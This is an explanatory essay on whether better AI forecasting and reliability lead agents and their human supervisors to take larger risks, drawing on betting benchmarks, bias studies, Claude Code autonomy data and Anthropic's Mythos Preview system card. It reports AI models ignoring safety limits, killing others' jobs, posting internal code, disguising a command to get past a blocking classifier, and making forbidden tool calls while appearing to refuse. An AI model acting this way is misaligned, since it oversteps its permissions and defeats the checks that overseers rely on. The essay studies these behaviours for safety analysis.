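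Under the Kelly rule, a stake should depend on how far the bettor's probability exceeds the one implied by the odds, not on confidence alone. A team with an 80% chance of winning warrants no bet if the odds already imply 80%. Grok's stakes followed its confidence closely but had a correlation of only 0.13 with its estimated advantage over the odds. It made money partly because favourites won more often than the odds implied. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the assistants made.

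The assistants were also slightly underconfident about their top picks, unlike the coding agents, although this may have been luck in a tournament with few upsets. How well an agent predicts outside events may be a poor guide to how well it judges its own work.

A larger bet can indicate that a model is more likely to be right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on whether other models had answered questions correctly, and bets of 40,000 or more won about 99% of the time. If a model can predict when it is likely to be right, it is reasonable for it to bet more in those cases. The rules capped each bet at a tenth of the starting money, so the experiment can't show how much a model would have risked if it could have bet everything.

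*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test without such a cap. It gave five models the equivalent of £100,000 each to bet with over a simulated Premier League season. The models had to build their own forecasting systems from past results, and each played the season five times.

| Model | Forecast error above the market's (log loss) | Average return | Lost everything in any run? |
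|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.016 | −7.9% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | −11.2% | No |
| GLM-5 | 0.054 | −51.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.068 | −66.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.080 | −89.6% | Yes |

Every model forecast worse than the market on the bets it placed, so it had no advantage and should have bet as little as the rules allowed. Many had first tested their systems on past seasons and found apparent profits that later disappeared. The models with better forecasts lost less and never went bankrupt, which goes against the idea that better forecasters will bet more until they face the same danger. However, those models also managed their money better. One GPT-5.4 run worked out that it couldn't beat the market and cut its bets to pennies, and one Claude run reduced its stakes after a series of losses.

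Agents did not always use the staking rules they knew. Nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning, but in 7 of the 25 runs the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it when betting. In 9 runs, possibly including some of those 7, the agent had no principled way of choosing stakes when it placed its bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for cautious Kelly stakes, failed to connect it to its betting program, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one match between Burnley and Luton. A limit on bet size would have prevented that loss.

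Someone whose forecasts beat the market's can still lose money by following the Kelly rule. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Market price | Forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 32% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 4% | 80% |

The forecast is slightly more accurate than the market by the Brier score. But a bettor who divides a dollar between the outcomes by the Kelly rule gets back only 72 cents on average, because the forecast is badly wrong about C and the rule sizes bets as if the forecast were true. Gu and colleagues prove that a different strategy turns better accuracy into profit in a market where a bet hardly moves the price. When accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the bettor buys each outcome that the forecast rates above the market price and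 sells each one it rates below, in proportion to the gap. In the example, this strategy makes money mainly by selling A.

Agents may also change their stakes for reasons unrelated to any forecast. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared how six models gambled when they had to bet $10 and when they could bet between $5 and $100. All six went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount. With that choice, they raised the share of their remaining money that they bet by 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Under fixed bets, the share rose by 10% after a loss, only because there was less money left. Variable betting also came with a higher limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choice, but it is still a warning that letting an agent set its own stakes can be dangerous whether or not its forecasts improve.

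### A direct test of risk compensation

Only one type of experiment seems to have tested language models for risk compensation by name. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, asked 20 models to make decisions as managers in various industries. To test for risk compensation, they described a risky choice with and without a new safety rule and compared each model's answers. They did this 1,000 times per model, using 200 business scenarios.

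The score for each pair of answers is

score = (answer with the rule − answer without it) / (larger of the two answers)

where a higher answer means more willingness to take the risk. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that ignores the rule scores 0. GPT-4o averaged 0.29. A model would get about that score if it chose 50% on a scale of willingness without the rule and 70% with it.

GPT-4o therefore showed some risk compensation, though it scored lower on this than on several other biases in the study. The score doesn't show how much of the safety gain the extra risk would cancel. If the new rule would have cut the danger by 90%, a model that took 40% more risk would still be much safer than before, but if the rule would have cut it by only 10%, the same response would more than cancel the gain. Taking more risk after a real safety improvement isn't necessarily a bias, as the skipper's case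 showed.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is mostly of historical interest. Part of any one model's score may also be due to chance in training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) retrained a small model three times with the same data, changing only the random starting point, and got risk-compensation scores of −0.11, 0.10 and 0.07. The original version of that model had scored 0.19. Scores might vary less between training runs of larger models, but a single score can't show whether they do.

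There has been one later test, though it doesn't settle the matter. *CogBias* (2026) reports that three models averaged 35.6% accuracy on risk-compensation questions in a biased condition and 41.4% in a neutral one. The difference is in the expected direction but fairly small. Accuracy here is how often the models gave the answer the researchers counted as correct, so it can't be compared with GPT-4o's 0.29. No one seems to have repeated Malberg and colleagues' test on the leading models of 2026.

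All of these tests ask a model what it would choose in a story, which is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The model may just be repeating how people in its training data talk about safety rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that fully refused a request in conversation often broke the rules when given the same request and the tools to carry it out. Some worded their reply as a refusal but made the forbidden tool call anyway. For risk compensation, agents could turn out to be more or less reckless than their scores on the stories suggest.

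### Harm that the agent foresees

An agent might correctly predict that an action will hurt someone and do it anyway. Tang, Li and Li (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that agents often fail to use what they know about danger. A model may correctly identify a command to delete every file as dangerous when asked, but still run it during a task. More capable models had the same problem.

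There are two possible reasons for this, and better foresight helps with only one of them. One is that the agent may not notice that its next step is an example of the danger it knows about. Tang and colleagues had a separate checker look at a more abstract description of each planned action, where the danger is easier to recognise, and this cut risky actions by 55.3%. Much of the problem in their tests therefore seems to have been a failure to notice the danger.

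The agent may also recognize the danger but give it too little weight. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 unit to an agent, and one way of finishing it would do 100 units of harm to someone else. An agent that gives other people's losses full weight will do this only if the chance of harm is below 1%. If it gives them only 5% of their proper weight, the harm counts as 5 units, and it will go ahead whenever the chance is below 20%. Better foresight still helps this agent, because it will hold back when it sees that harm is likely. But if it gives others' losses less than 1% of their proper weight, certain harm counts for less than the benefit, so it will go ahead even with perfect foresight.

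Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives evidence that an AI system can register that an action breaks the rules while carrying it out. It describes a few unwanted actions by early versions of the model. Researchers found that patterns of activity inside the network that they associate with rule violation were active during such actions, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain all of them.

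This doesn't show that the model predicted any harm in detail. A pattern linked to breaking rules could be active because the rule is mentioned nearby, or because the model is evaluating whether the rule applies. Even if the model did recognize a violation, it may not have predicted harm, just as a driver can know he is speeding without expecting a crash. Still, a model that recognizes a violation and continues needs a stronger reason to stop, and better predictions of the consequences provide one only if the model gives weight to those consequences.

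Similar evidence comes from the reasoning of OpenAI agents that attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored them. This finding doesn't show how much harm they expected to cause. An agent that wants a high score and cares little about the company it attacks could use better forecasts to plan the attack more effectively.

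Overconfidence may offer some protection in such cases. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to hack a system or evade oversight can reveal the agent, so an agent that can't tell which attempts will fail is less dangerous. A better forecast of its own success would remove that protection.

### Are newer models less reckless?

There is some evidence that developers are making reckless actions rarer. In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all its measures. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a set of automated safety tests published in June, Claude models behaved unsafely so rarely that explicit warnings could hardly reduce the rate further. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour in most of the other models, though unevenly. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios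 and found that telling agents they could quit made them substantially safer.

These results are evidence against the idea that more capable agents must be more reckless. They also show that training and instructions affect how much restraint an agent shows, and a developer can improve both separately from the agent's forecasts.

But a lower rate of reckless action doesn't guarantee lower risk. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for its previous models, partly because a more capable model can do more damage in the rare cases when it misbehaves. If reckless actions become half as common but each does three times as much damage, expected damage rises by 50%. OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned release over safety concerns also suggests that not every new model improves on the last.

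### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows whether a better forecast makes an agent take larger risks, because none changes only the forecast. Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't isolate the forecast's effect, since the new one also differs in skill, training and caution. Researchers would need to give the same agent forecasts of different quality while keeping its tasks and tools the same.

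An experiment to measure this would need at least three conditions. In the first, the agent gets a poor forecast and chooses its own stakes. In the second, it gets a good forecast but must keep the stakes it chose with the poor one. In the third, it gets the good forecast and can choose its stakes again. If average losses were 100, 40 and 70, in that order, the better forecast would have reduced losses by 60 with fixed stakes, and the agent's change in stakes would have cancelled 30 of that reduction, an offset of 50%.

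In another condition, experimenters could tell the agent that its forecast had improved when it hadn't, which would separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of trust in the forecast. The experiment should also include some losses that fall on other people, to see whether the agent uses its better forecasts to avoid them.

The worst losses are the hardest to measure because a short experiment may contain none, just as the server agent's log contained none. If the largest accidents happen once in 1,000 actions, each condition would need about 10,000 actions to produce ten of them, enough to notice a large change. Researchers would have to record each accident's size as well as how often accidents happened, since an agent with a better forecast might have fewer but larger ones.

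Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although most of the parts exist. Researchers could use Barkan and colleagues' contracts if they let the agent choose how much to stake on each one and made failure cost more than success earned. If the agent would lose $4 for each $1 it could earn, it should decline any contract with less than an 80% chance of success. An agent with a poor forecast would then decline nearly every contract. The researchers could give it a better forecast, which would give it a reason to accept more of them, and measure how many failures follow and how large they are.

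## Do people take larger risks when AI forecasts or acts for them?

The clearest documented case of people taking more risk with a safer agent comes from an AI developer's own staff. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far by a significant margin, meaning that it comes closest to behaving as its developers intend. Anthropic also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

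Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire him for harder climbs and he can take them to the most remote and dangerous areas, which can add more risk than his extra caution removes.

Early versions of Mythos Preview seemed unusually reliable, so Anthropic's staff used the model broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In most of them, the model acted recklessly, ignoring an obvious or stated safety limit to finish a task. When a researcher asked it to end a single evaluation job, it took down all the similar jobs other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it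 posted internal code on a public web page. Anthropic says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but the company hasn't seen it misbehave as severely.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as very low but higher than before. It considers separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. When people check a model less, its harmful attempts are more likely to succeed. Suppose a model acts recklessly 2 times in 10,000 actions and staff stop 90% of those reckless actions, so 0.2 per 10,000 get through. If a new model is reckless half as often but staff stop only half of its reckless actions, 0.5 per 10,000 get through. The new model then does harm 2.5 times as often, even with the same tasks and permissions.

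### Several changes at once

The Mythos Preview case doesn't isolate the effect of better foresight. The model probably predicted the results of its actions better than its predecessors did, but it could also do harder tasks and was more reliable. Staff may have given it more work mainly because it was more capable.

Anthropic lists three ways in which greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when something goes wrong, and it often works in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow. People also have a reason to watch it less, because it is useful when given more freedom, and only this third way is risk compensation.

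Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the offset either, because the company doesn't say how many tasks the model did or how many comparable incidents earlier models caused. A few dozen incidents could be a lower rate than before if staff gave the model much more work. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but a million outputs could still include almost 100 attempts.

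Anthropic is also reporting on itself, and it has an interest in seeming careful and technically advanced. But its account is more credible because it includes unflattering details, such as the admission that the company didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally. In tests that isolated the model's own tendencies, every version looked less risky than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the higher risk mostly to greater capability and the new uses it made possible.

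### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides broader evidence from millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

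Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience with AI agents, they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which doesn't necessarily mean they supervise less. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the interruptions less weight, and says that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Interrupting an agent can replace approving its actions when those actions can be undone. A user can stop an agent that is badly rewriting a draft and restore the old version, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has just deleted the only copy of a file. Most interruptions probably aren't safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic doesn't mention danger in any of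 the five most common reasons it lists.

Both figures may have risen for other reasons. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning how to change the default setting. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up.

Trust seems to grow separately from the models' abilities. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas better models should have caused a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and trying more ambitious work while the product itself improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

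Less intervention can also accompany better results. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is evidence that people who step back don't always lose the benefit. But a success rate is a very poor measure of rare, large losses, and Anthropic's later incidents with Mythos Preview happened in the same kind of setting.

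### How much protection do approvals give?

Asking people to approve fewer actions matters less if they approve almost everything anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

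A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Hyrax, a website that covers software tools, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

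In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the increase would cancel only about 4% of the safety gain in Hyrax's figures, because the classifier misses about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

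That calculation treats every missed command as equally harmful. But a classifier may miss the same unusual command every time, for every customer, while a person's lapses are scattered. An agent might also look for ways around the classifier. According to Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview acknowledged that auto mode had been right to block a command, then tried to disguise the command to get it through, but another check stopped it. Anthropic says that auto mode substantially reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

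Developers say they adjust how closely they supervise AI agents based on the danger. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more.

They said that how closely they check an agent depends on the task's importance, the consequences of the action, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have. They were more comfortable giving an agent limited, low-risk access than letting it access sensitive data or take destructive actions.

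*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions this way, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. The 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm skipped close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action.

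Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code can't undo what an agent did while writing it, such as reading a password file. The survey used self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so it can't show that autonomy causes careless approval. Some people may be more relaxed about both giving agents autonomy and approving their actions.

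### Confidence in AI help

AI help can make people more confident without making their work better. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. In another study they cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current agents. The mistaken belief is more relevant here, because a manager who shared it might take on too much work.

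*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that in a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI help improved performance on some tasks but worsened it by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A consultant who has seen the AI do well on one task may not notice when the next task is beyond its abilities.

Financial forecasts from language models can also encourage people to stake too much. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that the models expected recent trends in share prices to continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. If a forecast overstated a share's average return by half and understated its standard deviation by a fifth, an investor following the Kelly rule would hold about 2.3 times the correct amount,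 enough to lose nearly everything in the long run. However, the ranges in the study were too narrow because they left out extreme gains, so they don't show that the models underestimate crashes.

These studies show that people can become overconfident and that the forecasts can be too optimistic. Either could lead to larger stakes, but none of the studies measured whether people staked more because of the AI's help.

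### AI help in safety engineering

Before a machine is built or sold, safety engineers look for ways it could hurt someone. Siddique models what happens when an AI drafts this analysis and an engineer checks it. The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations rather than measurements from real safety work.

In the model, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer started fresh and looked for everything the AI had missed, together they would find about 95%. But Siddique expects the AI's draft to change how the engineer works:

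- The draft narrows the kinds of hazard that the engineer considers, which leaves 80% of her ability to find new ones.
- She spends most of her time checking what the AI found, which leaves 30% of that.
- She doubts herself when she finds something the AI didn't, and keeps only 70% of those findings.
- Her managers see how fast the AI is and cut her time from 40 hours to 24, which leaves 60%.

Multiplying these by her original 85% gives about 8.6%, the share of the AI's missed hazards that she now finds. Together, the engineer and the AI therefore find 65% + 35% × 8.6%, or 68%, of the hazards, which is less than she finds alone.

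| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer checks | 68% |
| One engineer analyses, AI does only the paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| One engineer analyses first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

A better AI would help, but it would have to be much better. By Siddique's formula, the AI would need to find about 84% of the hazards by itself before checking its draft was as good as using one engineer alone. (The paper gives 74%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

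The advantage of letting the engineer go first depends on her having as much time as before. Siddique's 90% figure is based on her still finding 85% of the hazards before the AI helps. If managers cut her time by 40% and she found proportionally fewer, the pair would find only about 67%, slightly less than when the AI goes first. Cutting her time is the part of the model closest to risk compensation, because managers use the AI's speed to save money instead of finding more hazards.

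### Cars that do some of the driving

Driver-assistance systems raise the same question about supervision. Anti-lock brakes, an early example, affected how fast some drivers went and how closely they followed other cars. Newer systems can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, so they may affect drivers' attention as well as their speed. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, so drivers rarely notice it and, by Hedlund's conditions, have little reason to change how they drive. Lane-keeping, by contrast, works all the time, and drivers have more reason to look away the longer it runs without a problem.

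In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software failed to predict her path. The employee whose job was to watch the road had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

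The car failed to forecast what a pedestrian would do, the employee wasn't ready to correct it, and the company had removed the second person who might have been ready. We can't tell from one crash how often this happens, or whether such cars crash more per kilometre than ordinary ones. It was also a test car, and a private owner may behave differently from an employee who spends whole shifts watching a car drive. Still, the employee's job was much like supervising an AI agent, because in both cases the person has little to do until a mistake becomes dangerous.

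### Do operators pull back when the danger seems greater?

If operators widen an agent's scope when it seems safer, they should narrow it when it seems more dangerous. OpenAI did some of this between July and September 2026, when it paused some of its training and shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Both decisions fit Trammell's idea of restraint.

They are weak evidence about forecasts, though. A company might pause because it has learned to predict its models' behaviour better, or because of public pressure after something went wrong. Shelving a release also limits what customers can do with a model, but may not limit what the company's own staff do with it.

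Anthropic treated those two groups differently with Mythos Preview. It offered the model only to a limited set of partners, mainly because of its hacking abilities, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It also held a model back from most of its own staff for the first time, for 24 hours of safety tests. After the tests found no sign of coherent harmful goals, staff used the model widely.

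The 24-hour test missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in later use. Anthropic says the test included too few of the long working sessions in which that behaviour appeared. The company responded to the incidents partly by changing how it trained the model, which is another way to reduce risk and lets an operator keep the wider scope.

Individual developers don't seem to become more careful when they know about the dangers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions carelessly may see more problems, so the gap probably doesn't mean that knowing about problems makes people careless. Developers also may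 not see a problem that happened to somebody else as a reason to slow down.

Even an operator that pulls back after accidents can lose more with a more reliable agent. Suppose an operator widens an agent's scope by 20% after every month without a serious accident, and halves it after one. With the old agent, the first accident comes after four months, when the scope is about twice the original. With a more reliable agent, it comes after twelve months, when the scope is nearly nine times the original. If damage is proportional to scope, the more reliable agent's first accident takes three times as long to happen but does over four times as much damage, and the operator cuts the scope only afterwards.

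### Matching scope to the worst possible loss

An operator can avoid this by basing an agent's scope on how bad an accident could be as well as on how often accidents have happened. Even after an agent has completed 10,000 actions without an accident, its chance of an accident could still be about 3 in 10,000 per action, because an agent with that risk has a 5% chance of producing such a record.

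If the operator is willing to lose an average of $10 per action to accidents and assumes a risk of 3 in 10,000, it should let the agent take only actions that could lose at most about $33,000. To let the agent risk $1 million at a time, the operator would need a record of about 300,000 actions without an accident. The record also has to come from similar work, which Anthropic's short test did not provide. Thousands of successful small edits provide little evidence about what an agent will do in a ten-hour session with access to a company's servers.

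People don't seem to match the autonomy they give AI agents very closely to the task. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. Developers did give high autonomy less often for security and compliance (39%) than for testing (53%).

Treating the dangerous actions differently may take little effort. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents take through its public service are irreversible. If that is typical, a person would need to check about eight of every 1,000 actions, which is less likely to cause approval fatigue than checking them all. But Hyrax's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so a person's approval isn't enough protection against the worst ones. An operator can also withhold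 the permission, keep a backup that the agent can't reach, or have the agent work on a copy.

Users may not be the best people to decide which actions are dangerous. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. People had also explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. This suggests that a company should set and test its strictest limits centrally instead of leaving them to each user. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may simply be tired. A system that widened an agent's permissions after every hundred approvals could therefore give the agent more freedom just because its user was tired.

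Making actions easier to inspect may help too. Wu and colleagues found that developers who looked at the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, though this may be because careful people do both kinds of checking. When the researchers asked developers what would lead them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible. Such measures would probably lead to some risk compensation, since developers say they would respond by granting more autonomy. But a limit on the damage from any one action still holds when the agent does more work, and a lower accident rate alone doesn't guarantee such a limit.

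Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this argument, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells the product that would become slower. Operators could test a different kind of supervision by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in ordinary work and counting how many get through. They would need to repeat the test as they widened the agent's scope, because people who caught the commands when the agent worked for ten minutes may miss them when it works all day.
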